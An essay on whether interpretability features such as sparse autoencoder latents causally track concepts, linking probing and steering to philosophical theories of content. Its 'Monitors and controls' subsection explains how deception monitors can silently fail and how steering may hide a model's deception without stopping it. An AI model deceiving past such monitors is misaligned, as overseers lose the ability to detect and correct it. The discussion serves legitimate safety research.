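# Whether interpretability features causally track concepts or merely correlate with them

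## What a feature is, and what it would mean for it to track a concept

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, but they don't write the rules it follows, so the network works without anyone knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training. They break the network's internal activity into parts and describe what each part does, very often with a label such as "reasoning" or "deception".

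Such a label is a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that the part is active when the concept is present in the input. This evidence is weak because many other things tend to be present at the same time.

### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on measuring causal claims about networks, uses a three-step example that is enough for most purposes:

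$$x \;\longrightarrow\; h_1 \;\longrightarrow\; h_2 \;\longrightarrow\; y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes in between. Each arrow is a function that computes the item on its right from the item on its left. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per layer for each token. Let $h$ be one such activation and $n$ the number of numbers in it, so $h$ is a point in $n$-dimensional space.

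Labeling the single numbers in $h$, which correspond to single neurons, mostly fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts. So researchers look at directions instead. A direction $v$ is a fixed pattern across all $n$ numbers, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the pattern is present in $h$. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, that the network combines two concepts by adding their vectors, and that a stronger presence of a concept makes its vector longer. The strong version, that every concept works like this, is false for some models. The weak version, that some do, has better support, but Sharkey and colleagues draw that support from the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders,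 and what those successes mean is in dispute.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, points out that influential interpretability papers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, and for the thing inside the network that responds to it. Philosophers call the thing inside the network the vehicle of a representation and the thing it is about the content. It is safest to keep "feature" for the item inside the network and "concept" for the property that the label names. Otherwise, saying "the network has a reasoning feature" assumes, before any experiment, that the item tracks reasoning.

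### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

There are two common ways to find a candidate feature. One starts from the concept. A researcher collects inputs, marks each as having the concept or not, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict the mark:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so $\hat{p}$ can be read as a probability. The learned direction $w$ is the candidate feature. A good probe shows that $h$ carries information about the concept, but not whether the network uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

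The other way starts without a concept and is designed to deal with superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to need far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores the extra features by letting their directions overlap. This works because each feature is active on only a few inputs, so two overlapping features are seldom active at the same time. However, a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it is still an open question whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or just a useful way to think.

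A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most entries can be off at any moment. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions $d_i$, each in the amount $z_i$. Each entry is a latent: its part of the encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder direction $d_i$ is what it writes. Training makes the following quantity small:

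$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this objective refers to reasoning, dogs or any other concept, or to what the original network later does with $h$. People label a latent afterwards, once they have looked at the texts on which it fires.

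The reconstruction also leaves out some of what the network uses, so the labelled latents don't account for all of it. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### A latent called "reasoning"

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a language model represents reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher collects one set of texts that contain worked solutions and another set that do not, then records each latent's highest activation in each text. The latent's score is the difference between its averages for the two sets, divided by the spread. The researcher keeps the latents with the largest scores (Ma and colleagues keep 100).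 Suppose the top-scoring latent fires somewhere in nearly every worked solution and almost never elsewhere, so the researcher labels it "reasoning".

Worked solutions, however, also contain words like "wait", "but" and "let", which bare answers mostly lack. A latent that fires only on the word "wait" would rank very high, because the procedure keeps only the highest activation, so a single "wait" in a thousand-word solution is enough to give the whole text a high score. Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem, which is the problem of explaining why a state triggered by both dogs and foxes means "dog" rather than "dog or fox". Labeling a latent "reasoning" therefore implies that it responds to reasoning and not just to words that accompany it. Experiments that separate the word from the reasoning are needed to find out how real latents behave.

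It commits them to two things. One concerns upstream dependence, meaning how the latent's activation depends on properties of the input. Does it fire because the text contains reasoning? The other concerns downstream dependence, meaning how the model's later computation and output depend on the latent. Does the model use it in order to reason? Sharkey and colleagues observe that a description of a component can give the causes of its activation or the consequences, and that it should preferably give both. The two can come apart in every combination:

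| Fires because of reasoning? | Model uses it to reason? | What the latent could be like |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fires on reasoning in any wording; without it, the model's own solutions get worse |
| Yes | No | Fires on reasoning in any wording; without it, the model does everything as before |
| No | Yes | Fires on "wait", in a recipe as readily as in a proof; raising it makes the model check its steps |
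| No | No | Fires on "wait"; raising it makes the model write "wait" more often |

The latent that merely makes the model write "wait" more often is easy to mistake for one that represents reasoning, because it has a real and repeatable effect on the output and makes it look more like reasoning. Ma and colleagues warn that turning up such a latent can change the style of the text even though the latent doesn't represent any reasoning. A downstream effect supports a label only if the label predicts that effect.

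Some evidence suggests that real latents split along these lines. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction most directly promotes in the output. The input score measures how well those tokens match the places where the latent activates, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, which means turning a latent up to push the model's text toward a concept. Latents with high input scores were rather ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Because both scores use a list of tokens to represent the concept, the result is more secure for words than for something like reasoning.

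A latent can also pass both tests, or at least come close. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes an SAE on a driving model. The researchers edited camera images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and measured how much each latent changed. Separately, they increased the same latents directly and measured the braking. Among the latents most responsive to an edit, those that rose more with the edit also tended to produce more braking. This trend across latents does not show that any single latent passes both tests. The edits were also easier to define than they would be for many concepts. Adding a red light to an image is fairly well defined, but it is much less clear how to add reasoning to a text without changing anything else.

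### Correlation, counterfactuals and interventions

"Depends on" has so far covered several relations. The weakest is correlation. $X$ and $Y$ are correlated if learning the value of $X$ changes the probabilities for $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show how correlation differs from causation. Low atmospheric pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm without causing it.

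Counterfactual dependence is stronger. $Y$ depends counterfactually on $X$ if $Y$ would have been different had $X$ been different. The trouble is that "had the needle been low, there would have been a storm" can sound true, because one naturally imagines the low pressure that would have put the needle there. The cure is to say how the needle comes to be low: someone opens the case and moves it. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer fix its value. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with $X$ the needle and $Y$ the storm,

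$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y), \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$$

Reading a barometer's needle tells you about a storm, but you learn nothing about the storm by moving the needle yourself. Similarly, working through a hard problem can produce both reasoning and the word "wait", so a latent that fires on the word correlates with the reasoning.

Not every way of reaching in and changing something will do. The philosopher James Woodward requires an intervention to be surgical, so that any change in $Y$ comes about through $X$ alone. The encyclopedia gives four conditions for an intervention $I$ on $X$ that is to show whether $X$ causes $Y$:

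1. $I$ alone determines the value of $X$.
2. $I$ does not cause $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
3. Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

A drug trial without a placebo group violates the second condition. Being given a pill may help the patient even if the drug is inert, so recovery after treatment does not show that the drug works. If all four conditions hold, the effect of $X$ is the difference in the value of $Y$ when the experimenter sets $X$ to $x$ rather than $x'$ under the same background circumstances. The effect can depend on those circumstances, since a latent could make a difference in algebra problems but not in chess.

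An intervention that is not surgical is called fat-handed. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. The term evokes a hand too thick to press one switch without also pressing its neighbours.

In a neural network, an experimenter can read and overwrite every number, then rerun the same input with everything else identical. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* treats setting a neuron to zero, or pasting in an activation from another run, as an intervention in this sense. The experimenter can control the value and keep hidden influences from affecting the choice of it with little effort, but confining the change to the target is much harder, on both sides of the feature.

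An upstream test changes the reasoning in the text and measures the effect on the latent's activation. Replacing a worked solution with its bare answer removes the reasoning, but it also removes the word "wait", the equations and most of the length. If the latent stops activating, any of these changes could be the cause.

Downstream, the target is the latent, and here there is an extra complication: the model never computes the latent. The SAE computes it from $h$, so an experimenter can act on it only by changing $h$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen language models, describes the common form of steering, which adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation:

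$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

If $d_i$ overlaps with the directions of other features, as superposition implies, adding it shifts those features too. The output may then change for reasons that have little to do with the labeled latent.

### Monitors and controls

How much of this matters depends on what the feature is for. Someone who uses a feature as a monitor reads its activation while the model runs and raises an alarm when it is high. This requires upstream dependence but not downstream dependence. Sharkey and colleagues write that it may be hard to tell features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but that a method that flags both can still help to catch the dangerous ones. They also accept a monitor that relies on correlation, provided the correlation continues to hold on the inputs the monitor will meet. But the correlation could stop holding without anyone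 noticing. A "reasoning" monitor that in fact responds to the word "wait" stops working once the model reasons without that word, and no one could tell this from its excellent score on the original texts.

Someone who uses a feature as a control turns it up or down to change what the model does. This relies on downstream dependence, so a latent that performs poorly on upstream tests may still work well. Fat-handedness does more harm here because the side effects change the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a steering vector that improves one behaviour may make the text less coherent or activate an unintended, correlated feature elsewhere, and that steering may suppress the visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. If the feature labelled "deception" really governs the vocabulary that tends to go with deception,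 turning it down could change the model's wording without stopping it from deceiving.

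## Correlation, law and asymmetric dependence in philosophical theories of content

Philosophers were arguing about labels of this kind decades before anyone trained an SAE. They asked what makes a mental state about dogs rather than about the many other things that occur alongside dogs. According to causal theories of content, roughly, the state is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph resembles both equally well, but it is a picture of Judy because she played a part in producing it.

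A theory of content is hard to state precisely because it has to explain content without presupposing it. The explanation may mention causes, laws and frequencies, but not what anyone means or intends. It also has to allow for misrepresentation. Smoke in a forest means fire in one sense of "means", but it can't misrepresent fire in the way that a thought can misrepresent a dog.

### Dretske's lawful connection

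In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information, which a signal can carry whether or not anyone reads it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ exactly when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

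Here $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the probability of fuel, given the reading, is 1.

These probabilities are not observed frequencies. Suppose that, by pure chance, A dials B's number every time C dials D's. D's phone rings whenever A makes a call, and a record of the calls would show a perfect match. Dretske denies that D's ringing phone carries any information about A, because a coincidence does not change the probability that A is dialing, given that D's phone is ringing. *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses a similar case from the 1981 book, in which all of Herman's children happen to have measles. If that is a coincidence, learning that Alice is one of Herman's children does not give anyone the information that she has measles, even though it is true that all of his children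 have it.

The coincidences lack a lawful connection, which Dretske identifies by whether it supports counterfactuals. Suppose two rooms are both at 72°F and one has a thermometer. The thermometer would not read 72 if its own room were at a different temperature, but changing the temperature next door would not affect the reading. So it carries information only about its own room, though its reading matches both. Or suppose that every sphere in some region happens to be plastic. A neural state might depend on a thing's being spherical and not on its being plastic, but someone who only counted cases would find that the state occurs with plastic exactly as often as with roundness.

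Dretske's requirement of a lawful connection between signal and condition rules out coincidence but allows a common cause. He accepts the barometer as a source of information about the coming weather, where low pressure is the common cause, but not tea leaves that happen to forecast correctly.

The demand for a probability of exactly 1 is more contentious. Dretske has three arguments for it. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that $s$ is $F$ (at 0.91) and that $s$ is $G$ (at 0.91) without carrying the information that $s$ is both, since the joint probability may be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies, because two links at 0.91 can give a combined probability below 0.9. Finally, no lower threshold seems principled. For example, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the ball someone just drew is red.

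Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the requirement is a mistake. The obvious worry is that almost nothing meets it, since a voltmeter's spring, for example, might always have weakened. Dretske replies that we hold such things fixed when we ask what a reading indicates, just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the molecules in it. The reply seems right about voltmeters, but Dretske admits that what we hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. On this account, you can't see that Jimmy has come home if it might be his twin Johnny, and whether it "might" depends on which possibilities are relevant. The claim that a state carries information about dogs is therefore incomplete until one says which alternatives to dogs are relevant.

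Even a perfect law linking an internal state to a property isn't enough to give the state content. All water contains oxygen, so every signal that carries information about water also carries information about oxygen. Information also can't be false, so it can't by itself explain how beliefs can be. Dretske answers both problems by appealing to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and non-birds, with corrections, until some internal state responds to the information that a thing is a bird. The state has then acquired the function of carrying that information, so if an airplane later triggers it, the child has misrepresented the airplane as a bird. Similarly, if a child who has learned "water" doesn't apply the word to rust or air, which both contain oxygen, then oxygen is not what the child learned to respond to.

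### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was not satisfied with Dretske's appeal to learning. Suppose a child has finished learning "dog" and the next day sees a fox in poor light, which triggers the dog state. Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But the same fox would also have triggered the state during the lessons, so one could equally say that the child learned "dog or fox" and has now applied it correctly. Replying that the teacher had only dogs in mind does not help, because that relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts, and content is what the theory is supposed to explain.

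Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, argues that causal theories have difficulty distinguishing what a state represents from what makes it true, whatever the details of training. Suppose that a state's truth condition is whatever causes it. A cause must be present to have an effect, so whenever the state occurs, its truth condition holds and the state is true. Any supposed error disappears once its cause is added to the content with another "or", which is how the disjunction problem arises.

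Counting only reliable causes doesn't help. A person may systematically mistake shrews for mice, which makes shrews a reliable cause of the mouse state (Cummins 1989, *Covariance II*). The problem also arises without mistakes. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of dogs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that nobody who thinks of a dog on hearing it has a false belief. The theorist must still explain why the thought means "dog" and not "dog or question about Fido".

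One proposal is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes foxes mistaken for dogs in the dark, but a question about Fido can cause the same state in good light. The proposal also allows the state to mean "dog in good light". Even if the state means "dog" when the light is good, the proposal doesn't explain why it should mean the same in the dark, rather than "dog or fox". Teleological theorists appeal to what a state is for, while Fodor looked at how its causes depend on one another.

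### Asymmetric dependence

Foxes trigger the dog state only because they pass for dogs, and dogs trigger it. Dogs would trigger it even if foxes never did. Fodor's proposal, which appeared in 1987 and went through several revisions, turns this one-sidedness into a theory of content. Call the state $R$. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, $R$ means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause $R$.
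2. If things that are not Xs also cause $R$, their doing so depends on Xs' causing $R$, and Xs' causing $R$ does not depend on theirs.
3. This dependence is synchronic, meaning that it holds at a given moment and does not consist in one law's having led to another over time.

Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, explains that each of these "laws" concerns a single person's state, holds only if other things are equal, and can appear or disappear with learning or injury. A systematic mistake also counts as a law in this sense. The laws connect $R$ with properties rather than individual things. Small horses reliably trigger thoughts of horses, but they do so by being horses, so there need not be a separate law about small horses.

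We can test whether $R$ means "dog" by breaking the law that dogs trigger $R$ and the law that foxes trigger $R$, one at a time, and checking whether the other still holds. If looking like a dog no longer triggers $R$, dogs stop triggering it, and so do foxes, because they triggered it only by looking like dogs. If instead the person learns to tell foxes from dogs, foxes stop triggering $R$ but dogs still do. The fox law depends on the dog law and not the reverse, so $R$ means "dog".

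The reading "dog or fox" fails the same test. Breaking the law that dogs cause $R$ also breaks the wider law that dogs or foxes cause $R$, because foxes then stop causing $R$ too. But stopping only foxes from causing $R$ breaks the wider law and leaves the dog law intact. So the wider law depends on the dog law, whereas if $R$ meant "dog or fox", the dog law would depend on the wider one. Cummins notes that for a truly disjunctive concept, the laws for its two halves would have the same status.

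The synchrony requirement rules out cases like Pavlov's dog. Food makes the dog salivate, and after enough pairings a bell does too, but only because food did. If history counted, the bell's power to cause salivation would depend asymmetrically on the food's power, and salivation would mean "food". Salivation may well be a sign of food, but it is not a thought that could be mistaken about food. Synchrony keeps salivation from meaning "food" because, once the training is over, cutting the connection between food and salivation would not instantly cut the one between the bell and salivation. The same requirement keeps $R$ from meaning "fox" for a person who somehow learned to recognise dogs only by looking at foxes.

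Cummins finds the requirement rather ad hoc and challenges it with an example. Broomhilda's tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and wouldn't recognise one, so she practises catching shrews, though she knows that only mice work in the potion. Shrews trigger her mental state only because she is training to catch mice, and mice would trigger it only because she has practised on shrews. This history is symmetrical, yet Cummins thinks her state clearly means "mouse". Excluding history removes the symmetry but doesn't seem to help, because nothing in Broomhilda's present ability to tell animals apart favours mice over shrews.

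### Electrodes, projections and jade

The dependence condition covers every cause of $R$ other than dogs, including some that seem to have nothing to do with dogs. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa imagine microelectrodes that fire the neurons whose firing is $R$, much as an experimenter can overwrite an activation in a network. Drugs, a tumour or a blow to the head might do the same. All of these would still cause $R$ even if dogs no longer did. If nearly every brain state can be triggered in this way, then hardly any brain state satisfies Fodor's conditions.

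Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, replies on Fodor's behalf that electrodes and drugs are only secondary causes, because a drug couldn't make you think of a cow unless you already knew what it is like to see one. That may be true, but it concerns how the person came to have the state. It makes the drug's power depend on cows in the way that the bell's power depends on food, and the synchrony requirement excludes dependence of that kind. Fodor could instead reply that his conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so states that don't meet them may get their content in some other way. This saves the theory from refutation by electrodes, but it risks leaving the theory with nothing to apply to.

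The next objection, which Fodor discussed in 1990, concerns the causal steps between the dog and the state. When you see a dog, it produces a pattern of light on the retina, and the pattern triggers $R$. Suppose, unrealistically, that there is just one such pattern. If the pattern stopped triggering $R$, dogs would stop triggering $R$ too. But if dogs changed their appearance, they would stop triggering $R$ while the old pattern still would. The dog law therefore depends asymmetrically on the pattern law, so the theory implies that $R$ means the pattern on the retina.

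The natural reply is that dogs produce many patterns, as well as barks and smells, and that no single one is essential. This stops $R$ from meaning any one pattern, because if one doggy look stopped triggering $R$, the others would still sustain the law connecting dogs to $R$. But it doesn't make $R$ mean "dog", because if changing how dogs look and sound broke that law, every pattern could still trigger $R$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is then no fundamental law, so the conditions give $R$ no meaning. If all the patterns were combined into one long disjunction, $R$ would seem to mean that disjunction rather than "dog", for the same reason that it seemed to mean the single pattern before.

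Jade raises the opposite difficulty, because the dependence runs both ways. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Let $R$ be the state that both triggered in someone at that time. If jadeite couldn't trigger $R$, nephrite couldn't either, and vice versa. So $R$ means neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite". The encyclopedia argues that $R$ can't mean "jade" either, since breaking the jade law breaks the laws for both minerals, and breaking either of those breaks the jade law.

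The encyclopedia's wording of the dependence condition might avoid the "jade" problem, because it covers only things that are not Xs. Every piece of jadeite is a piece of jade, so jadeite isn't a rival cause. But Fodor's own 1990 wording, which Uslu quotes, covers any property other than X, and being jadeite is not the same property as being jade. The encyclopedia's wording would also remove the theory's argument against the hypothesis that $R$ means "dog or fox". That argument relies on the dog law, which the condition would no longer cover because every dog is a dog-or-fox.

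Fodor's reply to a related case looks more promising. The case involves an imaginary liquid, XYZ, that no one can distinguish from water although its chemistry is different. Fodor argues that people intend to use "water" only for stuff of the same kind as their local samples, so if they could tell the two apart, they would still apply the word to H₂O but not to XYZ. This yields an asymmetry for water, but it yields one for jade only if the local samples are all of one mineral, because the intention doesn't single out either mineral for someone who has handled both.

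### What could explain the asymmetry?

The reply about water also relies on intentions, which themselves have content. Several critics, including Adams and Aizawa, raise this problem more generally. They ask why foxes should be able to cause $R$, a neurochemical event, only because dogs can. The natural answer is that $R$ means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs. But if that is the explanation, the asymmetry depends on meaning and can't also be what produces it.

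Fodor accepted that linguistic intentions and policies sustain the dependences in our own case, but he suggested that the pattern of dependence might be enough for content, however it comes about. One can state the pattern without words like "means", and Fodor took that to satisfy the demand for a naturalistic theory. Cummins uses an analogy to answer a similar move that Fodor makes about the mechanisms linking a state to its object. Suppose someone asks what caloric is and is told that it is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This answer avoids the word "caloric" and successfully picks something out, but it explains nothing. I think the analogy is fair, though it shows that the theory may be unexplanatory, not that it is false.

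There is one explanation of the asymmetry that doesn't mention meaning: foxes look like dogs, and the doggy look triggers $R$. Cummins examines this kind of chain, using mice and shrews, and finds that the asymmetry doesn't survive a closer look. With dogs and foxes, the possible breaks are these:

| Where the chain breaks | Do dogs still trigger $R$? | Do foxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs lose the doggy look, say through a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |
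| Foxes lose the doggy look, because the person learns the difference | Yes | No |
| The doggy look stops triggering $R$ | No | No |

Each animal's law has one link of its own and one that it shares with the other's. Fodor gets his result only if the dog law is broken at the shared link and the fox law at the foxes' own link. If both laws are broken at the same kind of link, the asymmetry disappears. Cummins concedes that Fodor could write this unequal treatment into the definition, and that he has no decisive rebuttal. But it is hard to believe that a state means "mouse" because of two counterfactuals that need different rules.

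### Stars and slow comets

Greenberg turns this into a more basic criticism by asking what it takes for one law to depend on another. Laws of this kind hold because of some mechanism. For law B to depend on law A, B's mechanism must include all of A's. For the dependence to be one-sided, B's mechanism must also include something more, so A's must be a proper part of it.

Greenberg's example is a person who mistakes slow-moving comets for stars. Fodor would reason that the law linking stars to the person's "star" state rests on how the person intends to use "star", so breaking it means changing those intentions, which would also break the law linking comets to that state. But the mechanism behind the star law also requires the stars to shine. If they cooled down or were surrounded by opaque dust, they would no longer trigger the state, while slow comets would trigger it as before. Neither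 mechanism contains the other, so neither law depends on the other.

Thoughts are an even clearer case. Someone who associates Van Gogh with stars may think "star" whenever Van Gogh comes to mind. That connection depends entirely on memory and belief, and it would remain even if every star stopped shining tonight or the person's eyesight became too poor to see stars.

A defender might say that the dust is only interference and that the star law still holds, since it applies only when other things are equal. Greenberg answers that if every such change were interference, a law could hold with no mechanism at all. The defender might instead say that if stars had always looked different, people would have applied the word to things that looked that way. They would have, but only because they would have learned different things. The synchrony requirement, which handles the case of Pavlov's bell,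 excludes appeals to what people would have learned, so it rules out this otherwise good reply.

Fodor's remaining defense is that his conditions are only sufficient, so "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals". Greenberg replies that sufficient conditions can still assign the wrong content to an actual person's state, so actual cases matter. Greenberg also argues that stipulation makes the problem of error too easy, since one could pick any property, stipulate that only the right causes have it, and "solve" the problem for the invented cases.

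Greenberg also explains why the theory seemed plausible. Everyone agrees that thoughts of Van Gogh trigger the star state only because it means "star". Fodor needs the different claim that they trigger it only because stars do, and the two are easy to confuse. Greenberg's criticism seems stronger than the one from electrodes because it requires only ordinary mistakes and associations.

### Rupert's Best Test Theory

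Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) does without dependences between laws. It covers only terms for natural kinds, such as animal species or chemical substances, and only where the person has no intentions that fix what the term applies to. A state then refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. To find that kind, one goes through the person's actual encounters and works out how often each kind triggered the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an invented record, from which these figures come:

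| Kind | Encounters | Times it triggered $R$ | Share of all triggerings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 6 | 4 | 4 of 8 |
| $K_2$ | 3 | 3 | 3 of 8 |
| $K_3$ | 4 | 1 | 1 of 8 |

$K_1$ is the most common cause of $R$, with half of all the triggerings. But it triggered $R$ in only 4 of 6 encounters, whereas $K_2$ did so in 3 of 3, so $R$ refers to $K_2$. The two columns of results correspond to different conditional probabilities. Rupert's theory uses $P(R \mid K)$, the chance of the state given the kind. The share of triggerings is $P(K \mid R)$, the chance of the kind given the state, which is the direction Dretske used. In this record $P(K_2 \mid R)$ is only 3/8, far too low for $R$ to carry the information that a $K_2$ is present. Rupert's theory makes room for error by allowing $R$ to refer to $K_2$ without carrying that information.

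Foxes cause little trouble because they trigger the dog state only at a distance on dark nights, so their overall frequency is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its notes that combining foxes with dogs gives a lower frequency than dogs alone. In the table, $K_1$ and $K_2$ together score 7 of 9, against 3 of 3 for $K_2$. The category "fox at a distance on a dark night" might score very well, but it isn't a natural kind. Only actual encounters count, which rules out electrodes for most people, who never have them in their brains.

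The theory handles other cases less well. For a small child, the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may produce the thought of a pig more dependably than pigs do. If questions count as a linguistic natural kind, the child's pig state refers to the question. Retinal images are a problem again. Whenever a dog triggers the state by way of an image, the image also triggers it, so dogs can't score higher than their images. Only the restriction to natural kinds rules out the images as referents.

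Relying on the actual record also removes Dretske's protection against coincidence. $K_2$ scores higher than $K_1$ on the basis of three encounters. If the person had met two more members of $K_2$ that failed to trigger $R$, its score would have been 3 of 5, below the 4 of 6 for $K_1$, and $R$ would have referred to $K_1$ instead.

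## Function, use and error as further conditions on representation

Unlike the theories so far, which focus on what triggers a state, teleosemantics focuses on what the state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function and thumping is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders of teleological theories usually define a thing's function as what selection favoured things of its type for doing. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. A brain state with a function could likewise fail to do what it is for, which would make error possible.

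### Rabbits, frogs and bacteria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical mutation that gives some rabbits neurons that fire, more or less reliably, when a dog is in view and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. The neurons' function seems to be to register dogs, since that is why rabbits have them, even though drugs and electrodes can also make them fire.

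Fodor objected that the same history fits a different description. A rabbit that freezes at anything that looks like a dog survives just as well, so sensitivity to things that look like dogs explains the spread of the neurons as well as sensitivity to dogs does. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't, so avoiding dogs kept the rabbits alive. But as Nicholas Agar argued, if the content has to specify what harmed the rabbits, "predator with such-and-such features" seems a better candidate than "dog".

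The rabbits escaped dogs by reacting to how dogs look, so the look was not a mere side effect the way the heart's thumping is. The look and the danger are both part of the causal explanation of why the neurons spread, and a theory of content has to specify which part determines what the neurons represent.

Millikan picks the part that concerns the state's consumer, the system that uses it. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. The consumer of the frog's visual state is its prey-catching system, and in the past that system fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped. So the state means "frog food". It doesn't have to be reliable, as long as food was there often enough for the system to benefit the frog overall. Critics say that the theory wrongly adds to the content everything else that had to be true for the frog to benefit, such as the fly not being infected and no crow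 standing nearby.

Neander picks the part that concerns the system producing the state. Selection can favour a visual system only for responses it actually has. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, not to their nutritional value, so the state represents small, dark, moving things. Light reaching the eye also triggers the state, but selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the thing outside, not the reverse. This addresses the problem that retinal images posed for Fodor and Rupert. The frog can still be wrong, as when one with a damaged brain snaps at an experimenter's hand.

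Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf about, while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski adds that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go there. This favours Neander's theory as an account of what the kimu can detect, but Millikan accepts the consequence and replies that a state need not represent what causes it.

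In Dretske's later theory, a state still represents what it has the function of indicating, but learning or evolution must also have recruited it to cause some movement. His test case was an ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down to sediment without oxygen, where it can live. A bar magnet held above the bacterium draws it upward, and it dies. That looks like an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

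Dretske proposed that a creature's states have definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of cues could be what the state indicates. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is finite after all. For a neural network whose weights no longer change, the list is already fixed when training ends.

### Swampman and trained networks

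If functions come from history, something without the right history has none. Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks about philosophy, and no one notices the substitution. But no process of selection produced Swampman, so on these theories his brain states have no functions and aren't about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

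Dretske used a second accident to try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. A storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel in the "tank". Nothing ever gave the gauge the job of measuring fuel, so it isn't broken, even if we are inclined to call it that. Millikan and Neander compare Swampman's apparent thoughts to XYZ, a liquid that only looks like water. They say that how these states strike us doesn't settle whether they are thoughts, just as how a liquid strikes us doesn't settle whether it is water.

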